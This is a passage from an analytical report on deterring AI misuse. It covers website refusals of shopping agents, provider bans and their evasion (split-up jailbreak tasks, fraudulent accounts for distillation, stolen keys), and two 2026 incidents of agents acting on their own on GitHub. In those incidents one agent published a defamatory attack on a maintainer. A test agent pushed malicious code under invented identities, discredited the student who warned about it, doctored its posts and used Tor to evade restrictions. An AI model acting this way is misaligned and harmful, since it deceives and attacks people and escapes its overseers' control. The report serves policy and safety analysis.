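| Refuses every identified agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | Hide |
| Also penalises hidden agents | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 1 | Hide |
| Raises the penalty | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 | −2 | Stay away |
| Admits half of identified agents | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 7 | Hide |
| Admits half and gives them a benefit | 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 7.5 | 7 | Identify |
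| Admits nine in ten | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 7 | Identify |

Without benefits or penalties, the condition reduces to a > 1 − d, which means a site has to admit identified agents more often than it misses hidden ones. If a site refuses all identified agents, a penalty can keep agents away, but it cannot make them identify themselves and do business.

The Ninth Circuit's ruling lowered L, at least under the hacking laws, which makes hiding more attractive. Better detection makes it less attractive. In September 2026 Amazon blocked Muse even though, by Amazon's account, Muse did not identify itself. But stricter detection also turns away more people who look like agents, which loses the shop sales.

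Paid access could raise both a and b, because a site has more reason to admit a visitor that pays. In August 2026 Cloudflare announced wallets for AI agents with an optional identity (Manic, 2026, *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*). Because the identity is optional, payment may get some agents in without making them easier to trace.

Even if most honest agents sign their requests, an unsigned request may not be much more likely to be abusive, because people's browsers do not sign either. Suppose a site receives 10,000 requests: 9,000 from people, 900 from honest agents and 100 from abusive agents. If no agent signs, 1 per cent of unsigned requests are abusive. If honest agents sign 800 of their requests, the share rises only to 1.1 per cent (100 of 9,200). If the site could exclude people's requests, the same signatures would raise the share from 10 to 50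 per cent. Signatures therefore help a site find abusers mainly when it has some other way to tell people from programs.

### Refusing an agent that acts for a user

Amazon's reasons for refusing agents concern security, ad billing and control. It says Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details, while Meta says Muse keeps them in secure storage and can use them without seeing them. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* reports that Amazon also argued in the Perplexity case that AI traffic forces it to filter out false ad views before charging advertisers. Amazon compares shopping agents with food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

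The opposing argument is that customers should be free to use software to buy anything they may buy by hand. In the Perplexity ruling, Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws, as did a group that included the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Mozilla. Under that reading, a website could use those laws to block software that its own customers had chosen.

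Perplexity also accused Amazon of stifling competition so it could promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements, according to Atkins (2026), in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*. Amazon has a commercial reason to keep agents out. It complains that they bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages, and advertising works poorly on an agent that goes straight to one product. But the security problem Amazon reports may still be real.

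An agent can address some of these objections by keeping passwords out of the model's reach, identifying itself so that Amazon can filter its page views, and paying a fee for the extra work. These measures don't help if a website objects to taking part at all. Amazon asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, and blocked Muse when Meta declined. Bishop's GeekWire report, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (2026), describes the block as part of a larger fight over who controls the relationship with the customer. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) says Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

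This suggests that signing would not have been enough to get Muse admitted. A small shop that refuses all agents mostly loses its own sales, but a marketplace of Amazon's size can make a rival's assistant much less useful by refusing it. The case for limiting the marketplace's freedom to refuse is therefore stronger.

### Refusing one user or one action

Sites often block an agent for all its users because they cannot tell who is using it. Suppose 10,000 people use the same assistant and one of them uses it to test stolen payment cards. A shop that can identify the assistant but not the individual user has to either tolerate the card testing or turn away all 10,000 people.

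Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes this loss of visibility and calls for a shared approach. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes one proposed tool, a Hashed User ID, which lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent. A new coalition, whose members are unnamed, is taking agent identity to the IETF. In the model above, such an identifier would raise *a* for honest users, because the site could exclude the thief and keep everyone else. The identifier would work only if the assistant's company assigned identifiers honestly and stopped the thief from opening a new account.

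A site can also limit what any visitor can do. Loosemore recommends checking any credentials an agent has and, for important actions, adding spending caps, a fresh confirmation from the customer, a receipt and a way to undo the result. These limits apply even when the site hasn't detected that the visitor is an agent. For example, a shop could require confirmation on the customer's phone before sending an expensive order to a new address, whether a person or an agent placed it.

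Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue for similar controls through APIs, the interfaces that services offer to other programs, rather than through incentives and penalties like those the law uses with human agents. An API lets a program do only what the service has chosen to allow, which is prevention in the strict sense. Comet shows the limit of this approach, because its assistant uses the same web pages as a person and so does not need Amazon to grant it API access.

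### Little evidence on abuse

No one seems to have published a measurement of whether signed identity has reduced abusive traffic. Most available figures come from companies that sell bot protection, and those figures measure other things. DataDome's data show that Meta has started signing, but not whether fewer impostors now use Muse's name. Cloudflare's test, done before Web Bot Auth was in wide use, showed how Perplexity behaved when sites refused it.

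A useful study would introduce signature checks at some sites but not at similar ones, then compare attempted fraud, successful fraud and the number of real customers turned away. It would also have to track the refused agents. If an agent stopped signing its requests and returned disguised as an ordinary browser, the site would record one fewer agent and one more customer, and the study would wrongly count the refusal as a success.

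## Banning misusers from hosted AI models

A website's owner sees only the requests that reach the site, but the company that runs the agent's language model can also see the agent's instructions and cut off the user. Bans have interrupted spying, fraud and propaganda. But in threat reports from 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI describe misusers who returned under new identities, switched to reserve accounts, or relied on models they could run themselves. A ban deters little when the user can easily replace the account.

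### What a provider can trace and refuse

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers. People reach it by logging in to an account, and programs reach it with an API key, a secret code sent with each request. The provider can compare payment methods, internet addresses and times of use across accounts, and it can usually read the requests. Some business customers have a "zero data retention" agreement, which means the provider does not keep what they send and has less to investigate later.

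A provider can refuse a single request or stop serving a customer altogether. The model may decline a request, or a separate program called a classifier may block it. To refuse a customer, the provider can close the account or demand proof of identity. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, can trigger an identity check, and users who fail it lose access.

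Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for misuse related to hacking. One person may hold many accounts, so the number of people is unknown. A misuser may also use someone else's account. Anthropic reports that in spring 2026, a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen API keys, and mixed the requests with those of the keys' owners. The logs pointed to the owners, who would also lose service if the provider blocked the keys.

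### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, a programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the intrusions succeeded.

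The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They divided the attack into small technical jobs that each looked legitimate. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, making several requests a second at its busiest. The deception kept Claude from refusing until the attack had gone on long enough for Anthropic to detect it. The pattern of activity was better evidence of misuse than any single request.

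Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them, warning affected organisations and working with the authorities. Anthropic does not say when the campaign began or how much the group did during those ten days.

The bans cut the group off from Claude, its main source of labour. Another model could probably have taken Claude's place, because the group relied mostly on freely available security tools linked by its own software. Closing an account also does not remove an intruder from a network or recover stolen files. The group appears to have passed its network access to other teams for longer-term use, and those teams may not have needed Claude.

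The bans and the publicity do not seem to have deterred others. By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same way of working in every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals. Attack software that anyone can download helped this method spread, and the method might have spread faster without the bans.

### Banned users who returned

In May 2026, a classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic traced the requests to a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. Anthropic banned the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the relays that hid where the requests came from. The platform's operator returned within days and was using subscriptions under new identities within weeks. The virologists kept reaching Claude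 through partner services with zero data retention. The operator also changed the platform to send sensitive biology requests to other models less likely to refuse them.

Another operator, in Bangladesh, rotated through 29 accounts to produce fabricated political news. Anthropic banned the accounts but expects the operator to try again, so it now looks for the same behaviour under any name.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also describes "recidivism" by an influence operation that probably came from Russia. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement described a website that OpenAI had publicly tied to a Chinese influence network in May 2024. Exposing the site had evidently not ended the wider effort.

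Links between old and new operations are often less clear. According to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), a social media account tied to one newly banned group had shared images used by an earlier operation, but OpenAI judged this too little to prove a connection. Another group discussed creating backup Facebook accounts in its work reports, which suggests that its members saw bans as routine.

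Providers can make it harder for banned users to return by sharing what they know about them. A tip from OpenAI about a repeat offender on ChatGPT led Anthropic to find and ban a Kenyan propaganda operation on Claude.

Nobody can work out from these reports how many banned users return, because the reports leave out users who gave up after a ban and users who came back undetected.

### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

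Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Developers often use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but a competitor can use it to copy a model without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had also got around its restrictions.

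Anthropic linked the accounts by comparing internet addresses, payment methods and the timing and content of requests. Tens of thousands of near-identical requests for expert data analysis from hundreds of accounts look suspicious, even though any one of them would look innocent. Anthropic also traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers.

Identifying the companies did not stop the copying. The table compares the numbers of exchanges that Anthropic published in February and September 2026.

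| Company | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count, but it ran its own resale service through a shell company |
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
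| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

The figures cover different periods, and better detection may account for some of the increase. Anthropic also competes with these companies and supports limits on chip exports to China, so it has an interest in how serious the problem appears. Still, there is no sign in the figures that bans and public accusations deterred DeepSeek or Moonshot.

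One reason is that each account matters little. In the February figures, accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. If replacing one cost $5 (an invented price), that would be less than a cent per exchange. Companies that resell access replace banned accounts as part of their business. Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 accounts at once.

Large pools of accounts also make misuse harder to notice. Moonshot spread almost 300,000 requests over 5,380 accounts in ten days. That is about six requests per account per day, few enough to pass for ordinary customer use. Alibaba used two main pools, and when Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second.

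### The price of a new name

Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick explained this weakness in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In their model, players meet random partners in a long series of prisoner's dilemmas. Everyone can see the record attached to a name, but a player can drop a name and start again under a new one.

If newcomers received the same trust as everyone else, someone who cheated would lose nothing by starting again as a newcomer. Newcomers therefore have to put up with bad treatment from established players for a while before they earn full trust, which Friedman and Resnick call paying dues. This deters cheating when people would lose more by going through it again than they would gain by cheating.

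Honest newcomers are also distrusted at first. Friedman and Resnick prove that when people can replace their names for free, no other stable arrangement produces much more cooperation in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. An entry fee would let players trust newcomers at once, but it would shut out people who expect to gain too little from taking part. Alternatively, a trusted body could issue each person one name that they can never replace, using cryptography that prevents even the issuer from linking the name to the person.

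Excluded phone companies also come back under new names, and easy name changes would weaken the link-cutting that helped traders in Ng and Shen's simulated market. Some of Anthropic's restrictions resemble dues for newcomers. For example, new API accounts using its Fable 5.1 model cannot alter earlier parts of a conversation, which copiers do to expose Claude's hidden reasoning.

Becker's condition can be adapted to bans. Let q be the chance of a ban, c the cost of a new identity, L the value of the lost access and g the gain from the misuse. A ban deters when

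q × (c + L) > g.

L is the value of the old account minus the value of what the user can get instead. If a new account works just as well, L is only the value lost while the user has no account.

Suppose a fraudster uses a hosted model to write scam messages and earns $500 before the provider notices. All the figures below are invented.

| Situation | q | c | L | q × (c + L) | g | Does the ban deter? |
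|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free account | 0.9 | $5 | $15 | $18 | $500 | No |
| Free account, certain ban | 1.0 | $5 | $15 | $20 | $500 | No |
| Verified account | 0.9 | $300 | $400 | $630 | $500 | Yes |
| Verified account, with replacements on sale | 0.9 | $60 | $40 | $90 | $500 | No |
| Free account, early detection | 0.9 | $5 | $15 | $18 | $15 | Yes |

If accounts are free, a fraudster who is certain to be banned still loses only $20. Replacing a verified account means paying someone to lend an identity document and losing income while arranging it, which is enough to deter the fraud unless criminals sell accounts that have already passed the check. Early detection works by reducing what the fraudster gains, because the provider closes the account after the first few messages.

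A well-equipped criminal can easily beat identity checks. Anthropic describes one who used bots to pass verification at exchanges and marketplaces and kept the accounts for later. The same criminal sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for data stolen from one victim, far more than a new identity is likely to cost. A ban is a stronger threat to a legitimate company that has built its product on a hosted model. The company could lose most of its income, so it has good reason to police its own customers.

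### When better detection weakens deterrence

A provider can close an account without knowing who is behind it. But punishing the person, company or state responsible requires identifying them, and a mistake harms an innocent party. Sandeep Baliga, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Alexander Wolitzky study this problem in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020). In their model, a defender faces several possible attackers, gets an imperfect clue about who attacked, and wants to retaliate only against the guilty one.

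Detecting more attacks strengthens deterrence if the additional attacks are as easy to attribute as the rest, but can weaken it if they are harder. For example, suppose a government imposes sanctions only when its attributions are right at least 80 per cent of the time. It detects 100 attacks and identifies the right culprit in 90. A new tool then reveals another 100, but the government identifies the right culprit in only 60 of those, and officials cannot tell the two groups apart. Its attributions are now right in 150 of 200 cases, or 75 per cent, so it stops imposing sanctions even though it detects twice as many attacks.

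Seeking more certainty can have a similar effect. Suppose the government is already confident enough to act against a group of suspects, then learns from further analysis that some are almost certainly guilty and others are doubtful. It still punishes the almost certainly guilty but now lets the doubtful ones go. That spares innocent suspects but also makes guilty ones less likely to be punished.

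Attackers also affect one another's risk. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others can attack more safely. Reducing false alarms avoids these problems and strengthens deterrence.

Shared and stolen accounts create doubt about who is using them. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic tries to link suspicious accounts to an organisation so that it can ban them together. This is more effective than closing accounts one at a time if the attribution is right, but a mistake could cut off an innocent company.

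### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run the model. The developer has no accounts to close or logs to read, and can't recall the copies. A company that rents out servers could still ban a customer who runs the model on them, but nobody can cut off a person who runs it on their own hardware.

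A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the consultant, which ended Claude's help with the design, but the system kept working because it runs on local models.

Refusing a request has the same limit. In October 2025, ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. According to OpenAI, the same user returned about two weeks later and asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user's reports on the wider programme described locally run models, including DeepSeek and Qwen. The user also reported that social media platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, which the platforms could do whichever model had written the posts.

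Attackers can also get around a ban by using stolen API keys, which criminals sell through brokers. Some of the attackers that Anthropic investigated used stolen keys together with attack software that anyone can download. AI made their attacks faster and cheaper, but they used familiar methods such as phishing, stolen passwords and known flaws in unpatched devices. Potential victims can therefore protect themselves without knowing who the attackers are or which model they use.

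Distillation further weakens bans. Anthropic warns that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards and that the danger grows if developers release them openly. As downloadable models catch up with hosted ones, L shrinks, and the misuser loses less from a ban, even a permanent one.

### Bans compared with refusing requests

Refusals of harmful requests apply to new accounts as well as old ones, so a misuser can't avoid them by returning under another name. In one of Anthropic's cases, a researcher in an unsupported country spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers blocked such work on the stronger models, so the researcher could use only the weakest ones. Anthropic estimates that these gave limited help, mostly clerical.

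Refusals can also push misuse to other models. Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model after Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. It then turned to an older Claude model and another US company's model because it judged their safeguards weaker. Refusals therefore protect best when other models of similar ability refuse the same request.

Users can get a harmful project past refusals by dividing it into harmless-looking parts. An Iranian malware developer had nine out of ten openly malicious requests refused, but had more success with smaller tasks spread over several sessions. Tracing can still catch such a project, because an investigator who reads all of the account's sessions can recognise it.

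Some requests are hard to judge even with the full history. Two researchers worked on venoms and toxins with little interference, because the classifier targets known biological weapons and their work could lead to painkillers as well as poisons. Blocking all such work would stop the development of useful medicines. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

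Bans can harm honest users in a different way, by wrongly closing their accounts. Suppose 10,000 of a provider's 100 million accounts are abusive, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags one honest account in 1,000. It would flag 9,000 abusive accounts and about 100,000 honest ones, so banning every flagged account would ban about 11 honest users for each abuser. An identity check would let most of these honest users keep their accounts, but not those who lack documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous.

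Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. The model would refuse risky requests from everyone else, and an approved laboratory that lost its access through misuse could not regain it with a new email address. This would disadvantage independent researchers who cannot get approval. Approval would also have to depend on more than where someone works, because the bird flu researcher appeared to belong to a credible institution.

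## AI agents of unknown ownership in public code projects

A model provider can close an account, but it cannot switch off an agent that someone runs on their own computer. Volunteers who maintain public software often deal with such agents without knowing who runs them. On GitHub, a website that hosts code projects, anyone can propose a change (a pull request), and maintainers can refuse it no matter who sent it. In two incidents in 2026, maintainers kept an agent's code out, but the agent did not stop. One agent attacked the reputation of the volunteer who had refused its code, and the other invented people to vouch for its code. The second agent stopped only when its operator ended the test it was part of, and the first probably stopped in a similar way.

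### A refused contribution to matplotlib

Matplotlib is a Python library for drawing charts, with about 130 million downloads a month. By early 2026, people using coding agents were sending its volunteers so many poor contributions that the volunteers began requiring each one to have a person behind it who could show that they understood it.

In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to a public code project. The account identified itself as an agent running on OpenClaw, a free program released shortly before that lets a language model act with little supervision. Scott Shambaugh, one of the project's volunteers, closed the proposal, and he describes the closure as routine in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. In a follow-up post, he explains that the maintainers had reserved the task for beginners. Writing it up and measuring the benefit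 had taken longer than making the change would have, and the effort was worthwhile only if a person learned from it.

The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words that accused Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity. It had searched his past contributions and the wider web for material, and it presented invented details as fact. According to Willison (2026), it replied to the refusal with a link to the post.

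The attack did not get the code accepted, but it persuaded people. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked directly to its post. One objection was that he should have judged the code, not the contributor. The maintainers later discussed the code and decided the improvement was too fragile and too dependent on the machine to be worth having. Judging the code first would therefore have led to the same refusal, but would have used the reviewing time that the rule was meant to save.

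### The search for the operator

The agent's public accounts showed what it had done but not who ran it. OpenClaw required no registration. The agent had used Moltbook, a social network for agents, which required only an unverified account on X. Two months earlier, participants in a workshop described in IST's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025) had warned of a "traceability crisis" of this kind.

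Shambaugh publicly asked the operator to come forward, and asked anyone who claimed the agent to prove it by posting a unique key from one of its accounts. A reader, Robert Lehmann, showed him how to collect the agent's public activity on GitHub. Shambaugh found that the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours in. The pattern suggests that a program was doing the work, but a person could still have told the program to attack.

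Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. They called the agent a social experiment and said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it before publication. The operator usually sent the agent messages of five to ten words, often telling it to answer comments without checking with them first. They had switched between models from several companies, so no single provider could see everything the agent did. After the backlash, they told it to "act more professional" and left it running.

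The agent's settings file included a description of it as a "scientific programming God" and an instruction not to back down. The agent could edit this file, and the operator said they did not know when the instruction had appeared.

Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a person had pretended to be an agent. The operator could post on the agent's blog, which linked them to the agent but did not reveal their name. Shambaugh had found clues to the operator's location and kept them private to avoid a witch hunt. He asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record. The account then became inactive.

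During the same search, the technology news site Ars Technica published an article about the case with quotations that AI had invented and attributed to Shambaugh. Readers knew whom to complain to, and the site withdrew the article and admitted the error. Its reporter apologised. Nobody could put the same pressure on the agent's operator, and the attack stayed online even after the agent had posted an apology.

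### Malicious code from a government test

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, accidentally caused the second incident. Its report, *Incident Report: unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing*, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. The Institute had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to find out the most the models could do.

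Agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet across 10 runs. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 (about one in five), and the other was among the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the exercise was hard, the filters were off, and faulty instructions made the task look impossible in some runs.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent apparently mistook a public GitHub project for part of the exercise and proposed malicious code to it. It wrote to the maintainers under invented names and used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer. Willison reproduces a 34.5-hour timeline of the episode from the Institute's technical report.

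SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that Sinan Can Demir, a University of Texas at Dallas student from outside the project, warned the maintainer on GitHub that the code contained malware. The agent denied it and tried to discredit him from its second account, but the maintainer refused the code.

The Institute discovered the problem separately, about three days after the first unauthorised actions. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began checking within minutes, found the pull request, and ended every run within about an hour of the alert. The agent was using Tor to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions, so those restrictions helped to expose it, but only because the Institute's monitoring flagged Tor traffic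 as suspicious.

### What the logs could and could not establish

The Institute had a transcript of every run, which Shambaugh did not. Over the following hours and days, staff searched the transcripts with software and by hand. They could tie each action to a model and a run, and count the runs in which nothing went wrong. They learned that the agent had edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and had considered adopting a new identity. They also found that one agent had left accounts and instructions that later agents used, so someone watching GitHub could easily have mistaken several agents for one.

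The transcripts were less useful for explaining why the agent acted as it did. The Institute is not certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. The technical report only summarises the agent's reasoning, and The Record reports that a smaller Anthropic model writes such summaries. A sender's logs also cannot show what happens after a message arrives, and the Institute could not establish whether anyone had opened the agent's messages, according to Socket's *UK Cyber Test*.

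Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it was analysing the incident. The assessment it published in September covered four other cases, in which Claude models had reached real systems during tests. Anthropic left the Institute's transcripts for a separate study.

Those four cases show that an explanation can change while the culprit stays the same. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, Anthropic at first mainly blamed the test set-up, partly because the models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that this reasoning was biased towards a convenient answer. Experiments helped to distinguish between the explanations. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked significantly less often when researchers added signs that the attack was unauthorised. In repeats of the incidents, newer models acted harmfully in about 30 per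 cent of runs, against about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. A developer can use such repeats to check whether a correction works. No outsider could do this for the matplotlib agent, because its operator had changed models and its settings might have changed too.

### Whether refusal or tracing changed the agents' conduct

| | Matplotlib | Government test |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of refusal | Kept the code out | Kept malicious code out |
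| What the agent did when opposed | Attacked the maintainer, then apologised | Denied the accusation and tried to discredit the person who made it |
| Who could identify the operator | Nobody outside | The Institute, from its own records |
| Time until the operator came forward or intervened | Six days after the attack | About three days, then one hour from alert to shutdown |
| How it ended | The account went quiet after the operator came forward | The Institute ended the runs |
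| Confidence that an agent acted autonomously, as rated by Lemieux and Abouzeid | Low | High |

The people on GitHub knew no more about who the second operator was than about the first. Demir and the maintainer were dealing with accounts under false names, and a warning posted on GitHub by an outsider had no obvious way to reach the Institute. They could learn who was responsible because the Institute kept records, read them and published what it found. An operator with the same records but less willing to embarrass itself could have deleted the accounts and said nothing.

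Refusal mostly made the agents behave worse. The matplotlib agent went from submitting code to making a personal attack, and the test agent became more deceptive when challenged. The matplotlib agent later apologized, and Shambaugh found no further attacks. The apology may have been a response to public criticism, but the operator had also told the agent to behave more professionally. The agent continued submitting code to other projects. In the government test, the only measure that clearly ended the misconduct was switching the agents off, which is incapacitation rather than deterrence.

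### Does deterrence have anything to act on?

Lemieux and Abouzeid compared 18 incidents from 2026, including these two, with theories from criminology. They conclude that classical deterrence "has no referent in the record", because it requires an offender who expects a sanction. They find a closer parallel in restrictive deterrence, in which offenders respond to punishment by changing how they offend instead of stopping.

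The test agent fits that description, since it rewrote its posts and considered a new identity after Demir's warning. But it may have done so without expecting punishment. It needed the maintainer to accept the code, and a public accusation made that less likely, so it had a reason to hide the evidence even if it didn't care about penalties.

Successful deterrence is also unlikely to appear in the record, because an operator who decides not to release an agent for fear of a lawsuit produces no incident to study. Lemieux and Abouzeid acknowledge that their sample contains no such cases. They also excluded misuse that people had directed, which removed the offenders most likely to weigh a gain against a penalty. Nobody had told the agents in these two cases that they would face a sanction, so their misbehavior doesn't show that agents would ignore a credible threat.

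The conclusion is more convincing for agents than for operators. Lemieux and Abouzeid themselves give the operator the main responsibility for preventing attacks like the one on Shambaugh, and an operator decides how closely to watch an agent. Let s be the cost of supervising it for a week, h the amount by which supervision lowers the chance of harm, p the chance that a harm leads to a sanction, and F the size of the sanction. A purely self-interested operator who is indifferent to risk supervises the agent when

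h × p × F > s.

Suppose, using invented figures, that supervision costs $20 a week and lowers the chance of harm by one percentage point, and that the sanction is $10,000. The operator then has a reason to supervise only if p is above 20 per cent. For an anonymous operator p is close to zero, and if it were 0.1 per cent, even a $1 million sanction would not be enough. The registered identities that Hadfield and colleagues propose would raise p if projects could recognise unregistered agents. That might be hard, because an agent can pose as several people, as the test agent did.

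Operators that are easy to identify are not always careful either. The Institute had a reputation to lose and kept detailed logs, yet it admits it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. It had not expected agents to use that access against real people, and it corrected its methods only after the incident.

### The people who have to refuse

On a public project, the person who rejects an agent's work is often named, whereas a company's software can reject a message without any employee putting their name to the decision. Shambaugh and Demir both became targets after opposing an agent, and so did agents that reported crimes in the simulated town. In a milder case, an agent that had been writing Wikipedia articles published several blog posts complaining after editors banned it, according to 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*.

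Shambaugh spent hours on the day of the attack drafting a reply, even though he was unusually well prepared. He already knew that the author was an AI agent and not an obsessive person who might hurt him, and he had removed his personal details from data brokers' lists and frozen his credit reports. Someone less prepared would have been easier to frighten. The agent could keep producing posts of about 1,000 words, and a single operator can run many agents.

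Checking code carries its own risk. Socket reports that when the malicious code was tested in an isolated container, the agent was briefly able to run commands there, although it did not escape or obtain any credentials. The same test on an ordinary computer could have done the tester far more harm. The Institute says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance instead of a technical barrier.

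Projects can move some of this work back to the sender, as matplotlib does by requiring contributors to show that they understand their code. A reader of Shambaugh's blog suggested charging agents the equivalent of $100 for each proposal, similar to the entry fee in Friedman and Resnick's model of names that are easy to replace. Another reader wondered whether a determined agent would extort the money from someone. A more likely problem is that a fee on declared agents, like a ban on them, would encourage operators to present their agents as people. The matplotlib agent lost its chance to contribute after disclosing that it was an AI, while the test agent got its code as far as review by using false identities.

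### Changes by the Institute, GitHub and matplotlib

The Institute has made the most specific changes. It is adding detailed network controls to its hacking exercises, where staff must now justify internet access each time. It is also adding monitoring that can block an action during a run, checking that tasks can be solved in the intended way, and searching past evaluations for similar behaviour. It plans an outside review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Most of these measures prevent harm or detect it sooner, and they work because the Institute controls the computers its agents run on.

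GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service. It helped the Institute remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. This repaired some of the damage but did not make it harder to open another false account. Matplotlib had a rule on human involvement before the attack, and in February its maintainers were still debating how to handle agents.

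Shambaugh wants laws that make agents identifiable and their owners traceable, and that require platforms to enforce these rules. Lemieux and Abouzeid also focus on platforms, and identify the creation of a new identity as the easiest point to interrupt an attack like the one in the government test. A check at that point would apply to every operator, including those who never come forward, but also to volunteers who have good reasons to contribute under a pseudonym.

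## Payments and law: records, revocable authority and liability

The volunteers on GitHub could refuse an agent's code, but they had nobody to bill for the trouble it caused. Payment companies know who their customers are, record every transaction and can often take the money back. Their records may still not settle a simple dispute. In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway, and the user disputes the charge.

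### Who can prove what

| Party | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| User | The conversation, if the app keeps a copy | That the shop knew of the instruction |
| Agent's company | The instruction not to buy | What the shop checked before accepting the order |
| Shop | An order through the user's account | What the user told the agent |
| Payment network | The charge | Which task the charge belonged to |

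Each record may be accurate, but nothing links the charge to that day's task. When the user connected the agent to the shop, perhaps weeks earlier, the agent received an access token, which is data that the shop accepts as permission to use the account. The token still works at the checkout when the user has asked only for a search. The instruction not to buy stays with the agent's company, which has little reason to produce it if doing so would make it owe a refund.

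Luitel proposes that the agent's company turn each request into limits that other companies' software can check, such as "no purchase". The user approves the limits, the agent's company signs them, and every company involved records the same random reference number for the task. The shop checks the limits before it completes an order. In the shirt case, this check would have prevented the purchase and the dispute over it.

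### Signed purchase mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, meets some of these requirements. It calls a signed permission a mandate. Suppose the user does want a shirt and asks the agent to buy a blue one for less than $30 overnight. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would work as follows:

1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates, which limit what it may buy and what it may pay. The user approves them on a screen run by ordinary code instead of a language model. The mandates contain the agent's public key and should expire as soon as the task allows.
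2. The agent chooses a shirt, and the shop returns a signed list of the goods and the price.
3. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for this purchase, tied to the shop's list by a fingerprint.
4. The company that holds the user's card details checks the payment against the user's limits before it releases anything the agent can pay with.
5. The shop checks the goods against the limits, and its payment processor checks that the payment is for this order.
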